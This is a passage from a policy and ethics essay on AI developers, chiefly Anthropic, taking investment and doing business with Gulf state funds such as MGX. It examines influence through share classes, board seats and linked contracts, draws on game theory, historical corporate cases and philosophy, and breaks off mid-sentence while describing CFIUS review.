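Companies have sometimes been right to leave a country before their own governments told them to. In the 1970s American law allowed Polaroid to sell film in South Africa, where the government used instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled black people's movements. Polaroid's workers had protested these sales since 1970, and the company left in 1977 after learning that its distributor was still secretly supplying the government. Congress did not impose broad sanctions until 1986, over President Reagan's veto. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) state that a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond obeying national law.

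Defenders of this view can reply that Polaroid is an easy example to pick in hindsight, and that a company free to act on its conscience may also act on its prejudices. But they could accept that companies have a duty to refuse deals that directly help a government repress people, as Polaroid's did, and still leave other decisions to elected officials. This exception would rule out some sales of AI to Gulf security agencies but would probably allow MGX's shareholding.

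If American approval were enough, nobody could criticise Nvidia for selling approved chips to Chinese companies. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) appeared in November, six months after Anthropic had asked for tighter controls on such sales. Anthropic does not treat legal permission as enough in its own business, since it refuses Chinese-owned customers whom American law may allow it to serve.

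Another problem is that companies help make the policies they defer to. Altman told senators that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want this. Axios noted that expanding abroad was one of the keys to making its huge investments pay off. When a government does what a company has asked for, the government's approval is weaker evidence that the deal is good.

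Lobbying does not make the decision illegitimate, since officials also heard opposing advice, including from Anthropic, and could have refused. But deferring to elected officials was supposed to relieve companies of responsibility for a judgement they were unfit to make. A company that campaigned for a policy has already made that judgement, so it shares responsibility for the result.

### Whether trade makes governments freer

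Kwon hopes that engagement encourages openness, as American leaders argued about China before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China has since become far richer, but Freedom House still rates it "Not Free," as it did then. South Korea and Taiwan are better examples for Kwon, since both traded heavily with the United States under dictatorships and became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s. Because individual countries can support either side, it is more useful to compare many.

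Trade might change a regime by making its people richer. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested whether higher income makes countries more democratic in *Income and Democracy* (2008), using data on about 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. They put Freedom House's political rights ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simply pooled the countries, a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.05 in a country's score five years later.

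That result could arise because some countries' histories made them both rich and democratic. The economists therefore compared each country with its own past, while allowing for worldwide trends. A doubling of income now went with a rise of only about 0.007, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also estimated how much each country's economy grew because its trading partners' economies did, and this growth did not make countries more democratic either.

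The margin of error for the 0.007 estimate runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.05, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. Trade might also spread democracy in ways that have little to do with income, such as contact with people who live under it. Giacomo Magistretti and Marco Tabellini found some support for this in *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*, which covers 1960 to 2015. They used the fact that cheaper air transport increased trade between some countries much more than others. Trade with democracies made countries more democratic, while trade with autocracies had no such effect.

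Kwon can reasonably cite that finding, but the Gulf monarchies have traded with democracies for decades and are already rich. AI may also have different effects from trade in general, because a government can use it to watch people. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

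## The view that money may be accepted but control of computing may not

Because AI can help a government control people, a company might judge each deal by what it gives the government, rather than by whether that government has a right to rule. Amodei took roughly this view in a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, dated 20 July 2025. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and sell its models in the region, but would not build large training clusters (groups of linked chips used to create new models) there.

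### The reasoning in Amodei's message

The argument for taking the money starts with how much is available. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and that staying at the frontier of AI would be "substantially harder" without it, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and American Bazaar reported that the company expected about $4 billion in revenue that year. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds in 2024, so Amodei was announcing a change of policy.

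Amodei wrote that he would not offer the Gulf states computing power because he expected AI to become the most powerful technology in the world, and he thought authoritarian governments that controlled its supply chain could use it "to gain military dominance" or leverage over democracies. He believed his competitors had stopped worrying about this. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him describing their median position as "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". Five gigawatts is close to the average electricity demand of New York City. This was Amodei's own description of his rivals, and the cluster OpenAI had announced for Abu Dhabi two months earlier was a fifth of that size.

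He thought an investment in shares was less dangerous if it was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". But he admitted that investors would gain soft power, because the hope of more money would make their later requests "a bit harder to resist". He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some requests. He planned to find out how much the company could raise without agreeing to anything, "and then hold firm if they ask".

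Six weeks later Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored.

A company's plan to stick to its limits is more credible if outsiders can see when it breaks them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile military hardware, and perhaps write these promises into their corporate governance. Anthropic could have made similar promises about investment by publishing a limit on the stake any authoritarian government may hold and a ban on side agreements. Instead, the public learned what limits Amodei had set from a leaked message he wrote.

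### Capital, customers and compute

Amodei's position treats three things differently: capital, customers and compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres on which AI runs.

| | What the foreign government gets | What the developer can do if they fall out | Amodei's view in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Shares, any profit on them, and some soft power | Refuse its money next time, though it keeps the shares it has | Regrettable but acceptable |
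| Customers | Use of models that run on machines elsewhere | Cut off its access | "Pure positive", if Anthropic enforces its rules on use |
| Compute | Chips and buildings within reach of its police | Stop sending chips, and try to disable those already there | Too dangerous |

The best argument for treating compute differently from money is that a government can seize a data centre on its territory by force. A fund that owns a few per cent of a company cannot order it to hand over a model, and if the fund tried, the company could go to an American court. But if the government in Abu Dhabi sent soldiers into a data centre there, no foreign court could make them leave. Someone could therefore reasonably object to building data centres there without having a view about what makes a government legitimate.

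It is less clear which data centres the argument rules out. WIRED reported that Amodei opposed large training clusters in the region, but elsewhere in the message he made sales there conditional on building no data centres at all. A data centre used only to answer users' questions also needs a working copy of the model. If the danger is that a government might seize the data centre, a very large one of this kind carries much the same risk as a training cluster. Amodei accepts in his January 2026 essay that smaller sites pose little danger. A limit based on size would therefore fit his reasons better than one based on whether a company trains models at the site.

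Amodei's view of customers is too generous. He expected sales to improve health and economic development in the region, and called them a "pure positive" on two conditions, which Tangermann quotes in *So Much for Ethical AI*: no data centres there, and proper enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy. Such benefits are plausible when the customers are hospitals and schools. But internet records that Biddle reviewed indicate that G42 and MGX have both set up their systems to let staff use Claude, Anthropic's model. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both companies, and Biddle cites research linking him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance.

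The records contain no information about how anyone at G42 or MGX uses Claude, and the staff may well use it to write code and summarise reports. Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks its rules only if it notices the violation. For anyone worried about complicity, some sales therefore warrant closer examination than the investment that Amodei was apologising for.

### Urging a ban and then joining in

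Amodei expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy. According to WIRED, he answered that it is consistent for a company to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then, if that policy fails and everyone else does it, to reluctantly do it too.

Someone who wants a practice banned may sometimes take part in it while it is legal. A politician who wants to ban large political donations may accept them while her opponents do, because refusing alone might only help the candidates who oppose a ban. But someone who campaigned against slavery could not justifiably start buying slaves after Parliament voted down a bill to abolish it. The cases differ because the campaigner objects to what each buyer does to the people he buys, while the politician objects to the effect of donations on elections in general, which she can do little to change by refusing her own.

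Whether Amodei's answer works therefore depends on what is wrong with Gulf money. If the problem is that unelected governments gain influence over the AI industry, he can compare himself to the politician. If Wenar is right that the rulers are spending wealth that belongs to their people, Amodei can't excuse taking it by saying that other companies would. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen examined similar excuses for wealthy people who support equality but keep their money. He found most of these excuses unconvincing, even though one person's donation does little to make a society equal.

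Another difficulty is that the policy that failed, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mainly limited exports of American chips. Anthropic had publicly supported it, but President Trump rescinded it on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). The framework would have limited the chips that Gulf states could buy, but it would not have stopped their funds from buying shares in Anthropic. A year later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* renewed his call for democracies to form a coalition and deny chips to their adversaries. It also lists mutual defence and a ban on AI-powered repression among the coalition's goals, but no rule about who may own an AI developer. Anthropic has therefore not broken the rule it campaigns for, but it has little public record of trying to stop AI developers from taking Gulf investment,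 a practice it has joined.

Amodei's principle would also permit more than he wants. By his own account, the industry had failed to agree on training clusters as well as on money. If a company may do whatever everyone else is doing once a ban has failed, Anthropic could train its models in Abu Dhabi. Amodei refuses to do that because he thinks the harm would be too great. He therefore distinguishes money from compute by the size of the harm, and his point about consistency doesn't help explain the distinction.

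Anthropic sometimes keeps to a rule that its competitors can ignore. It runs classifiers that filter out attempts to use its models to help make biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that these account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. Because Anthropic accepts this cost, its defence for taking Gulf money must be that refusing would cost much more than the classifiers do, or would prevent much less harm. Outsiders can check that claim against the company's finances, so it is more useful than a general claim about consistency.

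### A game with two companies

Amodei blamed the situation on a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by getting closer to the Gulf states. A simple game shows how such a race works. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to take money from an unelected government. A developer that takes the money gains 3, but this also gives the government more influence over the industry, so both developers lose 2. If only A takes the money, A ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 and B with −2. If both take it, each gains 3 and loses 2 twice, ending up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. In the table, A's result comes first.

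| | B refuses | B takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A takes the money | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses the money, A gets 1 by taking it and 0 by refusing. If B takes the money, A gets −1 by taking it too and −2 by refusing. A therefore does better by taking the money whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both take it and end up with −1, although each would have had 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

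Both companies would therefore gain from a rule that made them refuse the money. A promise to refuse would not be enough, because each could still gain 1 by breaking it. But a penalty of more than 1 for taking the money would make refusing better for each company, whatever the other did. Amodei's position is strongest in this game, because a company can rationally lobby for the rule and take the money until the rule passes, without contradicting itself.

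The companies might both refuse the money even without a penalty if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each refuses until one of them takes the money, after which both take it in every later round. The first to take it would gain 1 in that round and lose 1 in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, its later losses total *d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1 when *d* is a half or more, so a reasonably patient company would keep refusing.

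AI developers raise money repeatedly, and Anthropic, for example, took Gulf money in three rounds within nine months. But an understanding among developers to refuse Gulf money has to begin while they are all still refusing it, and by July 2025 Anthropic's rivals had already gone to the Gulf. An explicit agreement among competitors to boycott an investor might also break American antitrust law. A lasting rule would probably have to come from the government, which currently encourages the investment.

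### What the game leaves out

In the game, each company is assumed to care only about its own payoff. Taking the money always raises the taker's payoff by 1 and lowers the other company's by 2. A company that gave the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own would refuse the money, whatever the other did. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose, so it can hardly say that harm to others does not count.

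Amodei would presumably answer that the gain is not private either, because if a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer for everybody, the capital that keeps it there benefits everybody too. The whole case for taking the money may depend on this claim. It could be true, but every developer believes that the world is better off if it leads, and a fund that backs several rivals, as MGX does, gives none of them an advantage over the others. So some of the 3 that each company gains in the game is probably an advantage over the other company, and that part disappears when both take the money.

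Refusing might also make a shared rule more likely. Suppose B has already taken the money, and A's refusal would lead the government to ban such investment with probability *p*, leaving both companies with 0. Suppose also that there is no chance of a ban if A takes the money. A then expects −2 × (1 − *p*) from refusing and −1 from taking it, so a company that considered only its own interests would refuse only if *p* were more than a half. One that also counted B's losses would refuse even if *p* were zero. The same calculation applies if A's refusal might persuade B to give its money back.

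Taking the money might instead weaken the company's case for a rule. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson told Biddle that Abu Dhabi's stake suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism come from "a cynical policy position" more than from sincere conviction. The stake damaged Tokson's trust in the company but didn't change his view of restricting chip exports to China, on which he generally agrees with Anthropic. Undecided legislators might react less favourably. Amodei dismissed this kind of criticism as a "Comms Headache" and blamed "very stupid" commentators. But if a shared rule is the only way out of the race, the criticism matters beyond communications, because the company needs people's trust to persuade them to support a rule.

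Tokson also suspects that Anthropic talks about national security to avoid regulation. This part of his criticism is less convincing, because in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei asks for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for that.

Finally, the harm may depend on which company takes the money. If a careful company accepts it without conditions, the government may gain little influence. Suppose this lowers the cost to each company from 2 to 1. Taking the money would then produce a total gain of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so even a selfless company should take it. But suppose the company is the industry's best-known critic of authoritarian AI, and its acceptance convinces everyone that such money is harmless. If that raises the cost to each company to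 4, the critic would lose 1 by taking the money and should refuse out of self-interest. Anthropic is both careful and well known as a critic, so it fits both cases, and the game does not show which one applies.

### If someone else would do it anyway

Many people defend a dubious deal by saying that someone else would make it if they did not. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Applied to Gulf investment, it implies that Anthropic would achieve little by refusing MGX's money if MGX could easily invest in another developer instead. But Anthropic would also lose little by refusing if it could easily raise the money from another investor.

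MGX cannot fully replace an investment in Anthropic, because only a few companies develop frontier models and MGX already has stakes in two of the others. If Anthropic had refused its money, MGX might have had no stake in one of the most valuable of these companies. But a company cannot always choose its shareholders. In 2024, for example, a firm owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala agreed to buy nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

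It is hard to know how easily Anthropic could have replaced the Gulf's money. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors wanted far more than it offered. But in July 2025, when the company was worth much less, Amodei thought going without the Gulf's money would be a serious loss.

The philosopher William MacAskill defends a version of the replaceability argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He considers people who take well-paid but morally controversial jobs to give the money away. He argues that if somebody else would have done the job anyway, taking it adds little harm, while the donations are additional because the other person would probably have kept the money. Anthropic could similarly argue that the Gulf states would have invested in AI anyway, and that another developer would have spent less of the money on safety.

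Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that people must count even their tiny shares of a large harm. This is a good answer to a developer who says that its own deal adds too little to a government's influence to matter, but not to one who says that another developer would add the same amount.

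William Pitt, the British prime minister, faced that second argument in 1792, when opponents of abolishing the slave trade said that other countries would take over Britain's share. He replied that the trade would never end if every country waited for all the others to agree. His reply works best when a refusal can set an example, as Britain's eventually did.

Bernard Williams thought that people may sometimes refuse to take part in something even if their refusal changes nothing. *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. He can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he strongly opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take it. Williams thought this was wrong because each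 of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He argued that someone who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's choices make that useful has lost his integrity, by which he meant acting from one's own convictions.

Glover was less sympathetic to this kind of refusal. He discussed the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that a person should not let a lie come into the world through him, even if it comes anyway. People who live by this idea risk caring more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about those they could have helped.

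Amodei seems to reason like MacAskill about money and like Williams about compute. If rivals will build enormous clusters in the Gulf anyway, Anthropic's refusal to build one there does little to keep computing power from the region's rulers. The refusal makes more sense as a decision about what Anthropic itself will do. But if Amodei accepts that kind of reason for compute, critics can ask why it does not also apply to money.

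One answer is that George objected to weapons research in particular, and might have accepted a grant from the same ministry to study crop diseases. A training cluster in Abu Dhabi would violate Anthropic's central commitment, to keep powerful AI out of authoritarian hands, far more clearly than a small shareholding would. A company also may not be able to have integrity in Williams's sense, since it has no convictions apart from those of the people who run it and work there. But some of Anthropic's staff presumably joined because of what the company said about authoritarian AI, and Amodei was writing to them.

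### Google's withdrawal from mainland China

Google's experience in China is a useful test because the company first accepted censorship and later refused it. In January 2006 it opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, that left out results the government banned. Google's executives argued that a censored service would give Chinese users more information than no service. They also said they would reconsider if conditions became unacceptable. Amodei later planned to hold firm in a similar way.

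Google did reconsider four years later. In January 2010 it announced that it had lost some of its intellectual property in an attack from China, and that the hackers had tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor its search results. On 22 March it began sending visitors from google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, and kept engineers and advertising staff on the mainland.

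The withdrawal did not bring Chinese users a freer internet. The research firm Analysys International estimated that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36% at the end of 2009 to about 20% a year later. Baidu, a Chinese company that censored its results, gained nearly all of the share Google lost. The government also blocked many searches on Google's Hong Kong site. Few large companies followed Google. GoDaddy, which registers website addresses, stopped selling new Chinese ones two days later, but Microsoft kept its search engine in China.

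Google therefore achieved little under a replaceability argument. Williams could reply that it at least stopped doing the censoring itself. Its decision to stop also affected its later conduct by giving staff a standard to hold their managers to. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on a new censored search service for China, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest. Google told the US Senate the following year that it had ended the project.

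The episode supports Amodei by showing that a company can enter a compromise with reservations and later act on them, and that it can refuse one kind of business in a country while continuing another. But Google could afford to leave, because analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, of nearly $24 billion in total. The hacking had also given it a commercial reason to leave. Amodei wanted Gulf money because he thought Anthropic would struggle to keep up without it, and a company in that position would find it much harder to keep to its limits.

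### When the same state offers both money and compute

A developer will find it harder to keep money and compute apart when both come from the same government, as they often do in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states as using energy and capital together to attract developers. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, finds state-backed bodies behind the region's large AI projects, particularly in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Varghese notes that MGX invests in data centres as well as in developers. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Fitzgerald reported that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

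A government in this position can press a developer to build without formally demanding it, by offering some money for shares alone and much more if the developer also builds a site. Amodei worried that the largest investments might come with conditions. The pressure may grow because building in the United States is getting harder, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to power grid limits, permits and local opposition. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

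State money can also pay for compute outside the investing state's territory. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, August 2026) reported that Singapore's GIC and the Australian firm Macquarie would fund and own new American data centres, which Anthropic would rent. GIC, already a shareholder in Anthropic, would thus also own part of the buildings. Singapore could not seize buildings in the United States by force, so Amodei's worry about seizure does not apply, but his worry about soft power does, because a tenant that needs more space has a reason to please its landlord.

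If MGX offered Anthropic the same arrangement, a rule against building in the Gulf would allow it. Amodei might even welcome it, because Abu Dhabi's money would be paying for computing power under American law. A rule against authoritarian governments controlling compute might forbid it, depending on what the lease let the owner do. Anthropic would have to decide whether it objects to where the machines are or to who controls them. It could find out how closely a fund ties its investment to the data centre by asking what the fund would pay for the shares alone. If the fund would pay much less, the difference is what its government is willing to pay for the compute.

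## Whether a state-backed investor gains influence over an AI developer

A fund can own part of a developer without controlling it. Amodei's case for accepting Gulf money depends on this, though he admitted that investors would gain some soft power. How much influence a fund has depends on the size of its stake, the rights that came with its shares, and how much the developer wants further investment from it.

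### Who owns what

Developers usually announce who joined a funding round and how much it raised in total, but not what each investor paid, so the table contains few exact sums. The entries for MGX come from Varghese. The February 2026 entry for GIC comes from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a list that Reuters compiled, and the May entry comes from MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

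| Investor and developer | Known purchases | Published figure for the stake |
|---|---|---|
| MGX in Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, joined the $65 billion round in May, and bought more when Anthropic went public in November | Unrealised gain of about $20 billion |
| MGX in OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment | None |
| MGX in xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 | None |
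| Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic | Joined the rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | None |
| GIC in Anthropic | Led the February 2026 round with Coatue and co-led the May round | None |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) in xAI | Joined the same $20 billion round as MGX | $3 billion invested |

Another Saudi company, Kingdom Holding, has put about $800 million into xAI. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal controls Kingdom Holding, and the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns about 17% of it. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors now own shares in a much larger company that also makes rockets and satellites.

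### How much of Anthropic MGX owns

MGX has not published the size of its stake in Anthropic, but its reported gain implies a minimum. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the unrealised gain (the shares' value minus what MGX paid for them) was about $20 billion on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. MGX cannot have gained more than $97.17 per share, so it must own at least $20 billion ÷ $97.17, or about 206 million shares.

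*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company. That implies about 13.3 billion shares in total, of which MGX's minimum of 206 million is 1.5%. The $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes some that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and to Amazon. MGX's minimum is 1.1% of that larger total. The $2 trillion value in TradeArabia's *Anthropic market cap hits $2 trillion on opening* (2026) is from the start of the day, and Anthropic was worth less by the close.

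The true stake is larger because MGX paid for its shares. If it paid a fraction *r* of the closing price on average, its holding was worth $20 billion ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Average price MGX paid | Number of shares | Value at the close | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the lower limit) | 206 million | $20 billion | 1.5% |
| One-third of the closing price | 309 million | $30 billion | 2.3% |
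| Three-fifths of the closing price | 515 million | $50 billion | 3.9% |

In the last row, MGX would have spent $30 billion on Anthropic. That seems unlikely for a firm whose first fund raised $49 billion and which has also backed OpenAI, xAI and many others. A stake of around 2% is a reasonable guess. For comparison, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares.

### Votes and board seats

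A 2% owner of an ordinary company has a small say in who runs it, and a 2% owner of Anthropic has even less. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed in October, divides the company's shares into five classes:

- Class F is a single share, which belongs to a company of the co-founders. It has 50.1% of the vote on general matters.
- Class T is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and gives them the power to elect most of the board.
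- Class A is the ordinary stock, with one vote a share. Anthropic sold this class to the public.
- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few matters and no claim on profits.

A state fund that buys Class A stock gets the same rights as any other buyer, and none of the share classes is specifically for foreign governments. A prospectus must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but it need not name a fund that owns less.

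Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote. MGX presumably owns Class A shares, since the public offering included no other class. Allowing for the large blocks of non-voting stock, the three holdings in the table would give it about 1% to 3% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders can outvote everyone else, and that the company warns ordinary shareholders in its filing that their votes will usually not affect the result.

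If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, however, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. MGX's voting weight would then double to between 2% and 6%, which could matter in a close vote. The founders' control also ends if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days.

Even then, the trust would keep its power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the trust elects four of the seven directors and existing trustees choose new trustees, so no investor votes on who the trustees are. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A fund that wanted to control Anthropic would therefore have to win over its founders, staff or trustees, and buying more shares would hardly help.

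MGX can't control the other two developers through votes either. OpenAI's non-profit foundation gained the power in October 2025 to appoint the directors of the business, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

A company can also give an investor a board seat as part of a deal. The venture capital firm Spark Capital got one at Anthropic in 2023, when it led a $450 million round. Spark Capital is the only investor that KSL reports as having a board seat, although GIC later led a round more than sixty times as large.

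Uber's experience shows how a board seat might give a state-backed investor influence over a company. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund invested $3.5 billion in Uber in 2016, and its head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. In 2019 an interviewer asked Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the Saudi government's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Khosrowshahi called it a "mistake" and compared it with a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He withdrew the remark within a day. Nobody has shown that the Saudis asked him to say it, but it is hard to imagine him being so forgiving if the murderers had worked for a government with no stake in Uber.

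### Information and consent rights

Private companies often promise their larger investors regular financial statements and sometimes a chance to question managers. They may also need investors' consent to sell the company or issue shares that rank above the investors' own. A single fund can rarely block these decisions alone, because the contract usually requires consent from only a majority of the investors in its class. Most of these rights end when a company goes public.

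*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's filing include an investors' rights agreement. The five financing agreements among them are with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. American law requires companies to file contracts that are material to investors, so the absence of a financing agreement with a state fund is some evidence that Anthropic kept to Amodei's plan of taking Gulf money without conditions. But a promise to brief a Gulf investor twice a year, for example, might not count as material.

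Information shared informally may be worth more to an investor than anything in its contract. MGX owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its directors reviewed the two companies' growth at the same meeting in October 2026. If both companies brief their large shareholders, MGX could learn more about the competition between them than either company knows. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so he could use that information in several ways.

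### The promise of later money

An investor with few votes may still influence a company that hopes to get more money from it. The Saudi National Bank, whose largest shareholder is the Public Investment Fund, owned almost 10% of Credit Suisse in March 2023. When a reporter asked whether it would invest more, its chairman said "absolutely not", mainly because a larger stake would have brought extra regulation. Credit Suisse's shares fell by about a quarter that day, and the Swiss government arranged its sale within a week. The chairman probably meant no harm, but his answer mattered because Credit Suisse badly needed money.

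Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from September 2026. Anthropic had far less money in reserve in July 2025, when Amodei decided to seek Gulf money.

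Anthropic still needs a lot of money in the longer term because it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. MGX's whole $49 billion fund would cover about a twentieth of that. This would be useful but not decisive, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public. The prospect of more Gulf money probably gave Gulf investors the most influence in 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic went public, and could do so again if the share price collapsed.

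### Linked contracts and OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

Investors can also gain influence through other business with a company they partly own. Several of Anthropic's suppliers openly combine investment with supply deals. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and Google's funding also comes with conditions. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

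State-backed investors are starting to form similar links. MGX and its partners own Aligned Data Centers, an American company that developers could rent from. SpaceX, in which Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have stakes, already supplies Anthropic with computing capacity. These links are indirect, and a fund with a small stake in SpaceX cannot cut off Anthropic's supply.

OpenAI's links with Abu Dhabi are closer. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that Sam Altman signed several agreements there on 2 November 2026, covering energy, government and investment, while Abu Dhabi's crown prince watched. In the main one, OpenAI and G42 will spend several years introducing AI across the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), which the emirate owns. ADNOC said it was the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's system for coordinating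 AI agents across a business. At the time, OpenAI was seeking a very large new round of funding, with help from Middle Eastern investors.

OpenAI was asking Abu Dhabi for money and selling to its state companies in the same period. The emirate therefore had an opportunity to make its investment depend on a contract, and OpenAI had an opportunity to offer better terms in the hope of an investment.

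It does not show that either of them did so. The signing happened during ADIPEC, an annual energy conference where ADNOC tends to announce deals, which could explain the date. An oil company also has ordinary reasons to buy AI, and Abu Dhabi had been investing in OpenAI for about two years without needing an ADNOC contract to justify it. Anthropic went public while a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies, and few people would see that timing as evidence of a bargain.

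The ADNOC contract also brings money to OpenAI, so its most likely effect is to make OpenAI dependent. Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, is an extreme example of such dependence. In the first half of 2024, G42 accounted for 87% of its revenue but owned only a small part of its shares. G42 could have hurt Cerebras far more by cancelling an order than by voting against its directors. OpenAI has far more customers than Cerebras had, but its position would still be weaker if the same government became an important investor, landlord and customer.

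### The threat to sell

A large shareholder can threaten to sell, which may lower the share price. Anthropic doesn't lose any cash when one investor sells to another, but a lower price would still hurt it, because it pays staff partly in shares and would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money.

MGX's stake is small compared with the whole company but large compared with the shares that the public can trade. Anthropic sold around 1.1 billion shares in the public offering, for about $94 billion. If MGX owns between 206 and 309 million shares, its stake is roughly a fifth to a quarter the size of the offering. Selling it all at once would probably move the share price.

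Selling would also cost MGX a lot of money. When the share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on the second day of trading, MGX's holding lost at least $1.7 billion, and the lower the price it sold at, the more of its gain it would lose. Early investors usually have to wait before they can sell, and Anthropic considered a longer wait than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. As other early investors sell, more shares will be traded, and a threat from MGX will have less effect.

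### What American review of foreign investment catches

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review a deal before or after it closes, and can impose conditions or recommend that the president block it. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that a venture fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company had sold its shares in Rain, a small AI chip company that Altman had also backed, after CFIUS intervened.

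CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 Congress has also let it review some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which probably include the leading AI developers. A smaller investment falls under this rule only if it gives the foreign investor at least one of the following:

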